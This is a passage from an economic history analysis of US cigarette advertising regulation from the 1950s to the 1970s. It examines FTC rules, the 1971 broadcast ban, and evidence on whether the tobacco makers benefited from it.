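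The end of fear advertising coincided with the guides, so the share prices cannot show how much of that recovery the FTC caused. Brown and Williamson had no publicly traded shares, so the comparison of large and small firms leaves out the company that reportedly fought the 1960 ban hardest. The gains also do not show that the large firms asked for the restrictions. The FTC opened the talks both times, and Calfee could not establish the reasons for the 1960 ban.

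Calfee doubts that the law would have stopped the makers from agreeing to limit health claims, since the FTC had been attacking those claims for years. If he is right, the makers were held back less by the law than by having no way to enforce an agreement. *Economic Analysis of Allegations in Cigarette Litigations* (2012) describes lawsuits in which plaintiffs alleged that the makers had conspired since the 1950s not to compete on health claims. The tar derby is hard to reconcile with a successful conspiracy, at least before 1960.

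### Whether the rules kept smokers in the dark

The rules may have helped the companies but harmed smokers. Calfee, in *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, argued that competition had led companies to warn smokers about cancer before the government did, and then to sell them cigarettes with less tar. The FTC stopped both by demanding proof that nobody could yet have. By Calfee's rough guess, half of the improvement in cigarettes between 1957 and 1986 came before the end of 1959. After the 1960 ban, the decline in tar and nicotine almost stopped. When *Reader's Digest* tested filter brands again in 1963, it found no real change since 1961 and blamed the FTC.

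The best defence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is that many of the health claims were false. For example, Reynolds had advertised Camels as an aid to digestion, but the FTC found in *R. J. Reynolds Tobacco Company* that smoking never helps digestion and may harm it. Peeler points out in *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* that companies also began advertising tar figures before there was a standard test. Calfee replies that the magazines used well-established laboratories, and that scientists at an FTC conference in 1958 reportedly considered the existing methods satisfactory.

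Even an accurate figure could mislead, because people don't smoke the way machines do. Smokers of weak cigarettes may take deeper puffs or cover the air holes in the filter. The FTC began publishing its own machine measurements in 1967 but eventually withdrew its approval of the test as "confusing or misleading", according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *FTC Acts to Prevent Tobacco Industry*. Calfee thinks the difference between machine and human smoking mattered less in the 1950s, when companies lowered tar by changing the tobacco and trapping particles in the filter rather than by diluting the smoke with air.

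Filters may also have persuaded worried people to keep smoking. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001) quotes an account in which consumers, once "educated on the virtues of filters", were ready for a filter cigarette with more taste, and Reynolds supplied one in Winston. Calfee argues persuasively that the 1960 ban slowed changes to the product. It is much less clear that tar advertising discouraged smoking, since sales rose throughout the tar derby. The fear advertising of 1953 and 1954, which was often false, may have done more to reduce smoking than the largely accurate tar figures that followed.

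### An industry code and a warning label

On 11 January 1964 an advisory committee to the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health officer, reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. It also associated smoking with a 70 percent increase in men's death rates at a given age. Tobacco company representatives had been able to veto any proposed committee member without giving a reason (Klebe 1979, *Actions of the Congress and the Federal Government on Smoking and Health*), so it was hard for the companies to call the committee biased. A week after the report, the FTC proposed to require health warnings on packs and in advertisements, and in June it issued the rule.

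The companies responded with restrictions of their own. *Decision and Aftermath* (Pontius, 1966) describes how nine manufacturers established the Cigarette Advertising Code, published it in 1964 and formally put it into effect in January 1965. The code ended celebrity endorsements, promotions on college campuses and other appeals to young people. It also barred nearly all claims about tar and filters, and Lorillard had to drop the name "Micronite" for Kent's filter. But the code did not limit how much a company could spend on advertising.

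The code's ban on tar claims worked only as long as the FTC supported it. In 1966 the agency gave way to the American Cancer Society and others who wanted smokers to have tar figures, and it stopped treating the figures as health claims. The code's administrator kept the ban, using the FTC's old argument that nobody had shown lower tar to be healthier. Lorillard, which was losing ground with Kent and about to launch a new low-tar brand, immediately stopped following the code. American Tobacco soon left too, although it had once avoided tar advertising. Its market share was slipping, and its new managers were bringing out low-tar brands. Many in the industry still thought that tar advertising hurt cigarette sales as a whole, but that did not keep companies in the code if they expected to gain from such advertising.

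The industry had more success in Congress. According to EBSCO, Earle Clements, a former senator who lobbied for the tobacco companies, reasoned that they could get a milder warning from elected legislators than from the FTC. Senator Maurine Neuberger wanted a strict warning on packs and in every advertisement, and suggested taking cigarette advertising off radio and television. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act, which President Johnson signed on 27 July 1965, required a warning only on packs. It barred the FTC for four years from requiring one in advertisements. It also barred states and cities from regulating cigarette labels and advertising, a provision known as pre-emption.

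The warning gave companies something to cite in their defense if smokers sued them, and Doron found that it had no significant effect on smoking. The companies supported the law mainly to avoid a harsher one, as some railroad men had in 1887. The law they supported did not limit their competition in advertising or put a special burden on small firms.

Scheraga and Calfee's finding that investors hardly reacted to the 1964 report or the labelling law fits Doron's view. A later study, *Settling the Smoke*, used daily returns for five cigarette companies and found significant abnormal returns across 23 regulatory dates between 1964 and 1971. It estimated the industry's total losses from antismoking policies at about $1.5 billion. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because this estimate includes policies much more threatening than a label on the pack.

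### Free airtime for anti-smoking messages

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, had a fairness doctrine that required stations that broadcast one side of a controversial issue to make sure the other side was heard. On 2 June 1967 the FCC upheld a complaint by John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, and applied the doctrine to cigarette commercials. Stations that carried them now had to give significant time to anti-smoking messages.

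This meant one antismoking message for every three cigarette commercials, according to Time's *Cigarettes and Society*. The American Cancer Society and other groups made the messages, often with volunteer help from leading advertising agencies, and stations broadcast them free. In the most effective one, the actor William Talman told viewers that he had lung cancer and would have less time with his wife and six children. He died six weeks after filming it. The cigarette companies had to answer with much blander commercials because their own code ruled out appeals to youth and hints of athletic or social success. Doron puts the value of the free airtime at about $50 million a year from 1968 to 1970.

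The ruling created a problem much like the one fear advertising had created. A company that bought three commercials got their whole benefit, while all six companies shared the harm from the anti-smoking message that followed. A company that quit television by itself would lose the benefit of its own commercials but still be harmed by the messages that its rivals' commercials triggered. If all six quit together, stations would no longer have to broadcast anti-smoking messages.

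Meanwhile the companies were spending more on advertising even though smokers were buying less. Doron calculates that the industry's average annual advertising spending rose by more than $60 million, or about half, between 1956–63 and 1964–71, which implies an increase from roughly $120 million to $180 million. The later period includes 1971, when the broadcast ban had cut spending, so the increase up to 1970 was larger.

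Cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 1.6 percent a year from 1964 to 1970, and by 2.6 percent a year in the last three of those years. These averages imply that consumption fell only about 3 percent in total from 1964 to 1967, and a drop of roughly that size occurred in 1964 alone, the year of the Surgeon General's report. The sustained decline began when the anti-smoking messages went on air, although cigarette taxes and prices were also rising.

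Doron attributes the increase to companies advertising harder to defend their shares of a shrinking market. The contest model predicts the opposite, because firms spend less when there is less profit to win. The increase would still fit the model if smokers had become easier to persuade to switch brands, as the rapid growth of filter brands suggests. Inflation and the growth of television probably also explain part of it. By July 1969, when the makers offered jointly to stop advertising on television and radio, their commercials there also gave their opponents free airtime.

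## The cigarette makers' offer to leave television and the law that followed, 1969 to 1971

In February 1969, five months before the companies' joint offer, the FCC proposed to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. The commissioners voted 6 to 1 for the proposal, according to Time's *The Rising Battle over Cigarette Advertising*.

The 1965 labelling act's limits on regulators were due to expire on 1 July 1969. In its notice of 5 February, *In the Matter of Amendment of Part* (1969), the FCC told Congress that it intended to ban cigarette commercials from radio and television after that date unless Congress objected. It reasoned that stations licensed to serve the public interest could not promote a product that was killing so many people, even if they also broadcast anti-smoking messages. The commission put cigarette makers' spending on broadcast commercials at $244.4 million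 in 1967, more than three-quarters of their total advertising. It urged broadcasters to drop the commercials voluntarily and promised them time to consider it.

The FTC posed a different threat, because it still wanted a health warning in every cigarette advertisement, including those in newspapers and magazines.

### From the House hearings to the broadcasters' plan

In April, *Time* reported that the makers were lobbying Congress to extend the 1965 law because that would block both agencies. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Cigarette labeling and advertising, 1969* (1969) records thirteen days of hearings between 15 April and 1 May. The committee's chairman, Harley Staggers, wanted Congress rather than the FCC to decide the matter. "We must bring in a bill to prevent regulatory agencies from taking over," he said, according to the Byrd Center's *The Public Health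 Cigarette Smoking Act of 1970*.

Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, testified on 23 April. He also chaired the executive committee of the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' trade association, and spoke for the manufacturers of "virtually all cigarettes produced in this country". According to SourceWatch's *Statement of Joseph F. Cullman, 3rd*, he testified that there was no biological or clinical proof that smoking caused disease.

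At the same hearings, the FCC's chairman, Rosel Hyde, said he would give up the broadcast ban if Congress required warnings in all cigarette advertising. Time magazine pointed out that this would make a ban unnecessary. Cullman had indicated that few companies would pay to tell people that cigarettes might cause cancer and death.

The House passed a bill on 18 June that suited the makers much better. It strengthened the warning on packs but barred the agencies from regulating cigarette advertising for six years, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse's *History of Tobacco Regulation*. It banned no advertising. Two days before the vote, the anti-smoking group ASH (1969) attacked the committee's bill in a newspaper advertisement that asked for action against cigarette commercials.

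The bill then stalled in the Senate, where Frank Moss of Utah and Warren Magnuson of Washington wanted a tougher one. The old limits expired on 1 July with nothing to replace them, which left the agencies free to act. Early in July the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a plan to phase out cigarette commercials, starting in January 1970. The trade weekly Broadcasting (1969) and Doron both describe it as a four-year plan, while Time's *Tobacco* gives three years. Several important people in the dispute had already criticised the plan as too slow, too complicated and too mercenary.

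### The offer of 22 July

Cullman told the Senate's Consumer Subcommittee on 22 July 1969 that each company he spoke for was "prepared to agree to discontinue all advertising of cigarettes on television and radio". The companies would stop in September 1970, when their main contracts with broadcasters ran out, or at any time after 31 December 1969 if the broadcasters released them from those contracts.

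The offer's one formal condition was that Congress pass a law saying that an agreement among the companies to stop advertising on television would not violate the antitrust laws. Cullman said that a collective withdrawal "would present substantial problems under the antitrust laws", and that a government promise not to prosecute would not be enough, because private parties could still sue for triple damages.

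Each company could lawfully let its advertising contracts lapse, but if they all agreed to do so, a broadcaster could sue them for conspiring to stop buying its airtime. Time magazine reported that the makers were worried about such suits. Cigarette commercials brought broadcasters about $225 million a year, so a claim for one year's lost revenue, tripled under antitrust law, would have come to $675 million. Actual damages would have been much lower because broadcasters could resell most of the airtime, but no company could know in advance how much lower.

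The television networks stood to lose about $150 million a year in cigarette advertising, roughly a tenth of their gross revenue, all of it from the evening hours when audiences were largest. Network executives told Broadcasting magazine that a sudden withdrawal would leave them with so much unsold time that other advertisers could hold out for lower prices. The networks might then take business from local stations to fill the gap. According to Time, CBS had already drawn up its 1969 budget without the $59 million it had earned from cigarettes the year before, but smaller broadcasters were less prepared.

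Vincent Wasilewski, the president of the broadcasters' association, testified after Cullman. He dropped his prepared text and called for "a complete wipeout" of cigarette advertising in every medium within a year. He complained that Congress was about to single out broadcasting while newspapers and magazines kept their cigarette revenue. When the trade magazine *Broadcasting* asked 15 major publishers and their representatives, none planned to refuse cigarette advertisements.

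Wasilewski also said he thought broadcasters were unlikely to sue, yet Time reported that his association was determined to fight any antitrust exemption. The two positions are compatible if the association cared more about keeping the threat of a suit than about any actual suit. As long as the makers feared a claim for damages, they could not safely leave television together, and none of them wanted to leave alone.

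### What the makers stood to save

Doron argues that the makers knew a ban would be profitable. His main evidence is a 1968 Smith, Barney forecast that earnings per share would rise by roughly 25 percent for Reynolds and over 60 percent for Liggett and Lorillard. According to Doron, the brokers also thought the companies had an incentive to stop voluntarily and that the savings would help pay for moves into other businesses.

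Doron does not give the forecast's title or explain how the brokers reached their figures, but other numbers from the period make it plausible. Americans smoked 545.7 billion cigarettes in 1968, or about 27 billion packs, according to the Department of Agriculture. A saving of $225 million would have been worth about 0.8 cents a pack. Doron puts the makers' profit at about 1.5 cents a pack, so the saving would have raised it by about 55 percent, or by something over 25 percent if his figure is for profit after tax. This assumes that sales held up and that the companies spent none of the money on other advertising. Time reported that they had spent only $50 million on magazine and newspaper advertising in the previous year, so they had plenty of room to spend more there.

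Investors had noticed the potential savings before the cigarette makers offered to leave television. In April 1969 Time wrote that an FCC ban would save the companies about $225 million a year, which they could spend on acquisitions, dividends and other promotion, and that this prospect had helped tobacco shares rise modestly.

British experience also gave American executives little reason to expect sales to collapse without television commercials. Britain took cigarette commercials off television in 1965, and its smokers bought 112 billion cigarettes that year and 119.1 billion in 1967, according to the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse. These figures don't show what sales would have been without the ban.

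### From a private pact to a public law

Moss doubted that the makers needed an antitrust exemption but found the request reasonable and expected Congress to grant it. Congress instead banned the commercials itself.

A ban solved the antitrust problem because the companies no longer had to agree with one another to stop advertising on television. The law would require each to stop, and a broadcaster could not recover damages from a company for obeying a statute. The ban also bound companies that had not joined the offer and any that might enter the market later.

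A pact among the cigarette makers would have been weaker than a law, as they had learned when Lorillard and American Tobacco left their advertising code. A promise to stay off television would have been easier to monitor than one about the wording of advertisements, since anyone could see a commercial, but a company launching a new brand would still have been tempted to break it.

The rest of the bill took until the following spring to settle. The table shows how the main terms changed.

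| | House bill, June 1969 | Senate committee bill, December 1969 | Final act, April 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast commercials | Allowed | Banned from 1 January 1971 | Banned from 2 January 1971 |
| FTC rules on print advertising | Barred for six years | Barred until mid-1972 | Barred until July 1971, then allowed after six months' notice to Congress |
| Warning on packs | Stronger than in 1965 | Weaker than the House version | "The Surgeon General Has Determined That Cigarette Smoking Is Dangerous to Your Health" |

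The third column matters most for judging the offer, because the makers' chief worry in July had been the FTC. *Broadcasting* reported that their main aim was to prevent compulsory warnings in advertisements. Cullman told the senators that such a warning "tends to make advertising self-defeating". Wasilewski suspected an unspoken deal in which the makers would give up television and Congress would keep the FTC away from their print advertisements. Moss denied it and said he understood the offer to be unconditional apart from the antitrust request.

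The FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, nevertheless gave the makers much of what they wanted at the same hearing. He said his agency would take no action on the warnings before it reported to Congress in 1971. But he wanted safeguards in case the companies moved their broadcast advertising money, which he put at about $220 million, into print.

The Senate wrote a version of that safeguard into the bill on 12 December. Its committee had proposed barring the FTC from acting until mid-1972. A floor amendment moved the date up to 1 July 1971 and let the agency act sooner if the companies shifted to print so heavily that it amounted to a "gross abuse". The makers so got a delay of about two years from their offer, rather than the six years in the House bill. They had to put the warning in their print advertisements by early 1972, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette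 Smoking Act of 1969*.

The act also barred states and cities from making their own rules about cigarette advertising on health grounds. This pre-emption clause spared the companies from following different rules in different states. Mother Jones describes the clause, together with the warning on packs, as the companies' main defence against lawsuits by smokers for the next twenty years. The same account credits Cullman's bargaining with keeping cancer and other specific diseases out of the warning.

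The end of cigarette commercials spared the companies most of the anti-smoking messages, because the FCC ruled that stations no longer had to broadcast them. Stations kept showing some as a public service, but far fewer than before. The Tobacco Institute and several companies asked for free airtime to answer the remaining messages, relying on the same fairness doctrine that had been used against them. The FCC refused, and in 1971 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in an opinion by Judge Butzner.

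President Nixon signed the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act on 1 April 1970. Broadcasters had persuaded the House and Senate negotiators to delay the ban on cigarette commercials by one day, so that stations could sell them during the college football games on New Year's Day 1971. Cullman had offered months earlier to stop advertising on television if everyone else did, but Philip Morris continued until that last legal day. It spent $1.25 million on television that day, according to a newspaper report quoted in Reason's *Cowboys, Camels, and Kids*.

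### "Protection for a particular industry"

Some House members thought Congress was doing the cigarette makers a favour. Doron quotes Brock Adams of Washington, John Dingell of Michigan and a colleague from Oklahoma, who jointly called the bill "sweeping carte blanche protection for a particular industry". Bob Eckhardt of Texas said it "would cut off debate on the hazards of smoking".

Doron presents these remarks as objections to the broadcast ban but does not date them. The bill the House passed in June contained no ban. If the members were speaking about that bill, the protection they meant was its six-year bar on agency action. Eckhardt's remark could apply to either version, because keeping warnings out of advertisements would also have limited what smokers heard. The quotations are therefore good evidence that some members distrusted the industry's influence over the legislation, but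 weak evidence that anyone in the House saw the ban itself as a favor to the cigarette makers.

Doron counts no more than forty members in the House's anti-cigarette group and says that they hailed the final act as a major victory.

### The broadcasters go to court

Six companies that owned radio stations sued to overturn the ban, and the broadcasters' association joined them. No cigarette maker was a party to the case. A panel of three federal judges ruled against the broadcasters by two to one on 14 October 1971.

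In *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), Judge Oliver Gasch held for the majority that the Constitution protected product advertising less strongly than other speech. He wrote that the stations could still say whatever they liked about smoking and had lost only the revenue from broadcasting other people's commercials.

The broadcasters also argued that Congress had no good reason to ban the advertisements on radio and television while allowing them in print. Gasch answered that a small child can follow a commercial but cannot read a magazine, and that broadcasters use public airwaves under a government licence. In support of the first reason, the opinion cites Cullman's testimony that print "appeals to a more adult person" and was therefore a better place for cigarette advertisements.

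Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented. He thought cigarette commercials took a position on a public controversy, since the courts had relied on that idea when they required stations to broadcast the other side. In his view, Congress could require warnings, forbid deceptive claims and give opponents time to reply, but it could not end the argument by removing both sides from the air.

Wright also argued that the makers had wanted to leave because the anti-smoking messages had made their commercials unprofitable, yet no company could safely give up its commercials alone. By his account, a joint withdrawal would save them about $250 million a year, end most of the anti-smoking messages and ease the pressure for FTC action. He called the act a "dramatic legislative coup" for the industry.

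Wright's account of the makers' position is convincing, but one piece of his evidence rests on a wrong date. He wrote that the commercials and most of the anti-smoking messages left the air on 1 January 1970, and that smoking rose that year as a result. They left a year later. Americans bought 7.5 billion more cigarettes in 1970 than in 1969 while both were still on the air, so the ban cannot have caused the increase.

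The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in 1972 without writing an opinion of its own.

### Whether the makers wanted the ban

Doron concludes that the industry deliberately captured the regulation. The makers' choice of dates supports him. They turned down the broadcasters' gradual plan and an FTC proposal for 1971, and offered to leave television sooner than either proposed. The law let them stay four months longer than Cullman had offered, and a year longer than the earliest date he had mentioned. The makers also left it to the broadcasters to challenge the ban in court.

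Their behaviour before July is harder to explain on this view. In February the FCC proposed the same limit for every company, with no antitrust risk. Companies that wanted a ban could simply have let the 1965 limits on regulation expire. Instead they lobbied for a law that would have stopped the FCC. The same law would have stopped the FTC's warnings, so they may have opposed a ban they wanted in order to avoid the warnings. But the House bill would have allowed them six more years on television, in a contest that was already losing them customers, and they apparently preferred that to regulation by either agency.

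Over the next few weeks, the cigarette makers' chance of getting such a bill shrank. The Senate's leaders would not pass it, the agencies were free to act from 1 July, and the broadcasters had begun to give up the commercials themselves. Broadcasting's reporters thought that only strong restrictions proposed by the industry could still head off tougher action by the government. The makers had to concede something, and giving up television would hurt them least. A warning would have weakened their advertisements in every medium, whereas leaving television saved money, removed most of the anti-smoking messages and left their print advertising untouched.

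So the threat best explains why the offer came in July, and the prospect of relief from competing on advertising explains why the makers offered to leave television rather than accept warnings. The third possibility, that they made good use of a defeat, describes the bargaining that followed, in which they got pre-emption and a delay in the FTC's rules, though on worse terms than the House had approved in June.

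There is less evidence that the makers wanted to shut out new competitors. Mother Jones says that Cullman saw this advantage, and Time had pointed out in April that a ban would make new brands hard to market. But Cullman asked only that the existing makers be allowed to make an agreement, which would have left newcomers free to advertise on television. It was Congress that closed television to newcomers, although the makers may have expected the FCC to do so eventually if Congress did not.

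The companies may not all have been equally willing to leave television. Time reported that Cullman spoke for all nine American manufacturers, and he said that each had authorised his statement. No company publicly disowned it in the days that followed. The chairman of American Brands, the former American Tobacco, merely predicted that "the battleground for cigarette sales will probably switch to other media". But the companies' interests differed. The Smith, Barney forecast implied much larger gains for Liggett and Lorillard than for Reynolds, and a company about to launch a new brand had more use for television than one relying on established brands. The joint statement shows that the companies were willing to appear united, but any earlier argument would have taken place in private.

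## What the broadcast ban did to spending, sales, profits and new brands

When their commercials went off the air in January 1971, the cigarette makers moved most of the money into print and billboards. They had spent $217.4 million on television and radio in 1970. In 1971 their spending on other advertising rose by about $152 million, so the ban saved them only about $63 million. The table shows their reported advertising spending in millions of dollars.

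| | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 | 1973 | 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television and radio | 217.4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Newspapers | 14.7 | 59.3 | 63.1 | 65.3 | 80.5 |
| Magazines | 49.5 | 98.3 | 96.1 | 92.4 | 114.6 |
| Billboards and public transport | 11.7 | 60.6 | 67.5 | 63.2 | 71.4 |
| Direct advertising and other | 21.4 | 31.2 | 30.9 | 26.6 | 40.3 |
| **Total** | 314.7 | 251.6 | 257.6 | 247.5 | 306.8 |

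The $2.2 million for 1971 must have paid for commercials on 1 January, the last legal day. Philip Morris reportedly spent $1.25 million that day, which would be more than half of the total.

### How long the savings lasted

Doron puts the saving in 1971 somewhat higher, at $80 million, and claims that spending over the next five years stayed well below its 1964 to 1971 average. Qi (2011) reports instead, in *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, that spending dropped sharply but passed its old level within five years.

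The two accounts differ mainly in what they count. The table leaves out promotion, such as payments to retailers and free samples, which makers also use to take customers from rivals. Including promotion, the makers spent $361 million in 1970, $491 million in 1975 and $639 million in 1976. Consumer prices rose by about 39 percent between 1970 and 1975, so after inflation, spending was almost back to its 1970 level by 1975 and well above it in 1976.

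Doron's claim holds for 1972 and 1973. From 1974 it holds only if we exclude promotion and adjust for inflation. His figures seem to come from a narrower count, since they imply average spending of about $180 million a year from 1964 to 1971, while cigarette makers reported about $290 million. Qi is more reliable on how long the relief lasted.

From 1967 until the ban, cigarette makers spent between $306 million and $315 million a year on advertising. If spending would have stayed at its 1970 level without the ban, they saved about $195 million in total from 1971 to 1974. That is less than they spent on television and radio in 1970 alone, and they probably spent some of it on extra promotion.

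The contest model predicts a lasting fall in spending when a ban removes the most effective medium. Qi argues that static models, in which firms choose only once, cannot explain why spending fell and then recovered. In Qi's dynamic model, what a firm spends this year also affects its position in later years. Such models usually treat advertising as an investment in goodwill, a preference for the brand that outlasts the campaign but gradually fades.

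An example shows how goodwill can produce this pattern. Suppose a brand's goodwill fades by 30 percent a year. Before the ban, its maker buys 30 units a year at $1 million each to keep goodwill at 100 units. Without television, each unit costs $2 million, and the maker decides that 60 units of goodwill are enough. It spends nothing in the first year, while goodwill falls to 70. In the second year goodwill would fall to 49, so the maker buys 11 units for $22 million. After that it must replace 18 units a year, which costs $36 million, compared with $30 million before the ban. If all its rivals do the same, market shares don't change and every firm spends more.

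Qi estimated the real model using once-confidential company records that lawsuits against the tobacco industry had made public. Solving such a model exactly is impractical because each firm's best choice depends on the present and future position of every rival. Qi simplified it by assuming that each firm considers only its own position and the expected path of the whole industry.

The 2013 version of *The impact of advertising regulation on industry* attributes 74 percent of the increase in spending after the ban to industry dynamics and 26 percent to learning. Industry dynamics are the changes in the firms' positions as they respond to the ban and to each other over several years. Learning would include finding out how to sell cigarettes without television. Together these account for the whole increase in the model, but other causes could also have contributed, and a different model might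 divide the increase differently.

New products accounted for at least part of the rise in the industry's advertising and promotion spending in 1976. Cigarettes with 15 milligrams of tar or less received about 20 percent of the makers' budget in 1975 and 40 percent in 1976. That was an increase of about $157 million, slightly more than the rise in the industry's total spending. The ban had closed the most expensive medium to cigarette companies, but it did not stop them from again trying to outspend one another, this time on low-tar brands.

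### Why sales rose

Cigarette sales rose 2.4 percent in 1971 and an average of 2.5 percent a year through 1975. Early estimates of the 1971 increase ranged from 1.5 to 2.3 percent, according to the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy. The highest estimate came from John Maxwell, a tobacco analyst at the brokerage Oppenheimer, who attributed part of the growth to a rising number of people aged 20 to 40, the heaviest smokers.

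Population growth explains most of the increase. Total sales rose by 13 percent between 1970 and 1975, but sales per adult rose by only 3 percent. Sales per adult peaked in 1973, less than 4 percent above their 1970 level, and had fallen back to that level by 1978. The decline in smoking of the late 1960s therefore stopped for several years after the ban.

The best-known explanation is that the ban also removed most of the anti-smoking messages. The economist James Hamilton predicted in 1972 that the ban would increase smoking, because he had found that the messages reduced consumption more than the commercials raised it. Motta (1997), in *Advertising bans*, calls this a plausible account of what happened in the United States, and Doron agrees.

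The timing fits this explanation less well than Doron suggests. Sales per adult fell by 0.7 percent in 1968, 3.8 percent in 1969 and 0.4 percent in 1970. The decline had almost stopped a year before the messages went off the air, even though the three television networks broadcast more of them in 1970 (1,560) than in 1968 (1,300).

*The Effects of Government Regulation on Teenage Smoking* (Lewit, Coate and Grossman, 1981) offers better evidence that the messages worked, at least on the young. Lewit, Coate and Grossman used a national health survey of teenagers aged 12 to 17, conducted between March 1966 and March 1970. Of the 5,308 teenagers in their sample, 1,814 were interviewed before the messages began in July 1967 and the rest afterwards. They allowed for cigarette prices, family income, parents' education and many other differences.

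The teenage smoking rate was 14.6 percent before the messages began and about 3 percentage points lower while they ran. It was 5.2 points lower in the first year but only 2.1 points lower in the second and 2.6 in the third, so the messages seem to have worked best while they were new. Before they began, each extra hour of television viewing was associated with a 1.1-point higher chance of smoking, but afterwards the difference was only 0.3 points.

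The survey covered too few years to separate the effect of the messages from other changes in teenage smoking. Lewit and colleagues cite other researchers who thought the messages' apparent effect on total consumption was a delayed response to the Surgeon General's report of 1964. That explanation fits the viewing figures less well, because the report would have had to change smoking more among heavy television viewers than among other teenagers.

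The interviews ended nine months before the broadcast ban, so Lewit and colleagues could only project its effect. They expected teenage smoking to fall by about another 0.6 percentage points, because teenagers would lose the commercials as well as the antismoking messages. But the teenage smoking rate rose from 15.2 percent in 1970 to 15.6 percent in 1974. It fell from 18.5 to 15.8 percent among boys and rose from 11.9 to 15.3 percent among girls. Doron's statement that growing numbers of young people took up smoking after the ban describes girls much better than boys.

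Lewit and colleagues attribute the small overall rise to price. Inflation was rapid and the federal tax on cigarettes had stayed at 8 cents a pack, so cigarettes became about 6 percent cheaper relative to other goods between 1970 and 1974. They estimated that this price drop would raise teenage smoking by 1 percentage point, more than the ban was expected to reduce it.

Price may explain much of the change among adults too. The paper's preferred estimate is that adults smoke 0.4 percent more when the price falls by 1 percent. A 6 percent fall would raise consumption by about 2.4 percent, or two-thirds of the 3.6 percent increase in sales per adult between 1970 and 1974. If so, most of that increase would have happened without the ban.

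Schneider, Klein and Murphy (1981), in *Governmental Regulation of Cigarette Health Information*, also found that smoking rose because cigarettes became cheaper, but they attributed the lower prices to the ban. According to Motta's summary, they argued that the companies spent less on advertising, which lowered prices and raised demand. The savings alone were too small to have this effect. If the companies had passed on all $63 million they saved in 1971, the price of a pack, which was more than 30 cents, would have fallen by less than a quarter of a cent.

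A ban could also change prices by changing how hard the firms compete. According to Motta, advertising may bring new customers into the market, and it may also make people more attached to particular brands, which lets firms charge more. Banning advertising that has the second effect can lower prices and so increase smoking. In *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*, Tremblay and Tremblay conclude instead that a ban weakens competition, raises prices and reduces smoking.

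Simulations do not settle the disagreement. In a model by Tan (2006), advertising restrictions reduce smoking in the long run, mainly by changing market concentration. *A Dynamic Analysis of the U.S. Cigarette Market and Antismoking Policies* finds that the restrictions may increase smoking among the young.

Most economists who have studied the question find that advertising has little effect on total cigarette sales. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988) reports that Hamilton, and later Bishop and Yoo, found no significant reduction in demand from the American ban. *Menthol Cigarette Advertising and Cigarette Demand* (Kenkel, Mathios and Wang, 2015) cites a review of 137 estimates in which 10 percent more advertising typically raised demand by less than 1 percent. At that rate, the 20 percent cut in advertising in 1971 would have reduced sales by less than 2 percent,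 a drop that the fall in the real price could easily hide. Kenkel and colleagues also note that public health researchers generally believe advertising leads young people to start smoking, although economists have questioned whether their studies show cause and effect.

Even if advertising increases smoking, a ban on two media may do little to reduce it. Using international evidence, Saffer and Chaloupka (1999), in *Tobacco Advertising*, found that limited bans had little or no effect, while a comprehensive set of bans could cut tobacco consumption by 6.3 percent. This may be because companies shift their spending to media that are still allowed. In the United States in 1971, about 70 cents of every dollar that left broadcasting went into other advertising.

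The move into print may also have affected what people read about smoking. Magazines doubled their income from cigarette advertising in 1971, and a magazine that depends on an advertiser has a reason not to offend it. In a 1992 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Kenneth Warner and colleagues found that magazines with cigarette advertisements were less likely to publish an article on the dangers of smoking in a given year. The difference was greatest among women's magazines, where the chance was 5 percent with the advertisements and about 12 percent without them. Editors who already cared less about health may have been more willing to take the advertisements, so the comparison cannot show how many articles the advertisers' money prevented.

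### What the ban was worth to the companies

The $63 million that the makers saved in 1971 came to about 0.23 cents a pack. If profit was 1.5 cents a pack, as Doron estimates, the saving would have raised profits by about 15 percent, or by almost 20 percent if it was $80 million, as he says. The brokers Smith, Barney had forecast larger gains, the smallest being roughly 25 percent, for Reynolds. They apparently predicted correctly that the ban would save money but overestimated how much of it the companies would keep.

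The ban could also help the companies by ending the anti-smoking messages, if that kept smoking from falling further. Sales per adult fell by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1967 to 1970. If that decline had continued, the companies would have sold about 11 percent fewer cigarettes in 1975 than they did and earned about $50 million less in profit that year. Avoiding that loss would have been worth almost as much as the advertising savings of 1971, which were nearly gone by 1975. But $50 million is a high estimate of what the companies gained from the end of the messages, because cheaper cigarettes also supported sales and the messages already seemed to be losing their effect.

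Share prices should reflect what investors thought the ban was worth. The economists Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin concluded in a 1988 event study that the ban had benefited the industry. Lamdin (1999) retested this in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* and found no such gain.

The disagreement is easier to understand given that investors learned of the ban in stages, over more than a year before Nixon signed the law in April 1970. By then most of them must have expected it, so the signing could hardly have moved share prices much, even if the ban was very valuable to the cigarette companies.

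Suppose the industry's shares were worth $5 billion and a ban would add $300 million, or 6 percent. News that raised the chance of a ban from 60 to 80 percent should then have raised the shares by only $60 million, or 1.2 percent. Ordinary trading could easily hide a change that small. A researcher can add up the changes over many dates, but each date brings in more unrelated price movements, and the result may depend on which dates the researcher chooses.

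Each of the important dates also brought more than one piece of news. On 22 July 1969 investors learned that cigarette makers would stop advertising on television and that the FTC would take no action on warnings in advertisements before 1971. A rise in cigarette shares that day could have come from either piece of news. Investors learned from the FCC's proposal of February 1969 that a ban might save the companies money, but also that the government was becoming more hostile to smoking.

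Lamdin points to another difficulty in that regulation can change both a company's value and the return investors require. If a ban made cigarette profits more secure, investors would accept a lower return on the shares. The share price would rise once, when investors learned of the ban, and returns after that would be lower than before. Someone who looked only at the later returns might conclude that the ban had hurt the companies.

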